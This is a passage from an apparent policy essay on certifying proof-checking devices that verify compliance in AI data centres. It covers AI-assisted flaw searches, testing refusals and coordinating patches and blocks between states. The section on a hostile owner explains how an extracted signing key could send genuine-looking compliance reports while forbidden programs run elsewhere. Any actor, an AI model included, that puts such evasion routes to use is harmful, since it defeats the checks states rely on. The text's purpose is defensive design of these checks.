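If AI finds flaws in certified products at a similar rate, manufacturers will release more patches, and more products will run versions that their certificates don't cover. Maintenance procedures that take months would then become a bigger problem. Laboratories could benefit from AI too, because they can give a model the source code that most attackers lack. An AI search before certification might find a flaw like EUCLEAK much sooner than Roche did, though part of Roche's work was physical measurement. It would make sense to require such a search before a proof-checking device is first certified, and to repeat it whenever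 a much stronger model appears.

### When the owner is the attacker

A government that wants to defeat a proof-checking device in its own data centre already has the device and can study it for years, whereas a thief who wants to copy a YubiKey has to steal it, open it, record its emissions and return it before the owner notices. If the government extracted the device's signing key, it could send genuine-looking reports of compliance from an ordinary computer while forbidden programs ran elsewhere.

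The security target would therefore have to treat the owner as hostile, which is not automatic. Norway certified a network camera on the assumption that attackers could not connect anything to its local network. A proof-checking device with a similar assumption about its data centre could pass its evaluation and still be useless against a hostile owner.

Evaluators would also have to test refusals strictly, since the device's main job is to refuse programs without a valid proof. Patel points out that refusals are harder to test than successes, because a device can reject a bad input for the wrong reason. A checker might reject a false proof only because the file was too long, and then accept a shorter false proof. The device should therefore report the step at which a proof failed, so the laboratory can confirm the reason.

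Patching would also work differently. A firewall's owner normally wants a flaw repaired, but the owner of a proof-checking device might prefer to leave it in place, and the states that need the repair would be abroad. Withdrawing the certificate would not help those states much, because the device would go on approving programs.

Estonia's response is a better model. Whoever keeps the register of devices could stop accepting signatures from the affected ones, and other states would know at once that they could no longer rely on reports from data centres that use them. Stopping the AI systems as well would require devices with software that expires, as Aarne and Petrie propose.

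A flaw in a shared library could affect every device in every country at once. Blocking them all might halt much of the world's AI computing, and the repair could take a while. In the EUCLEAK case, BSI certified the first patched TPM five and a half months after Roche's warning, even though that product could be updated. Devices with two checkers from different manufacturers would be safer, provided the two did not share a cryptographic library. States could then switch off the faulty checker and rely on the other until it was repaired.

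The states would also have to agree in advance on who may order a block. If only the issuing body could order one, a government that benefited from a flaw could delay the decision through that body. If any state could block every device, it could use a minor flaw as a pretext to stop a rival's work. A compromise would be to let each state stop relying on a device immediately, as the Arrangement already allows after a dispute, but require several states to agree before anyone shuts the devices down.
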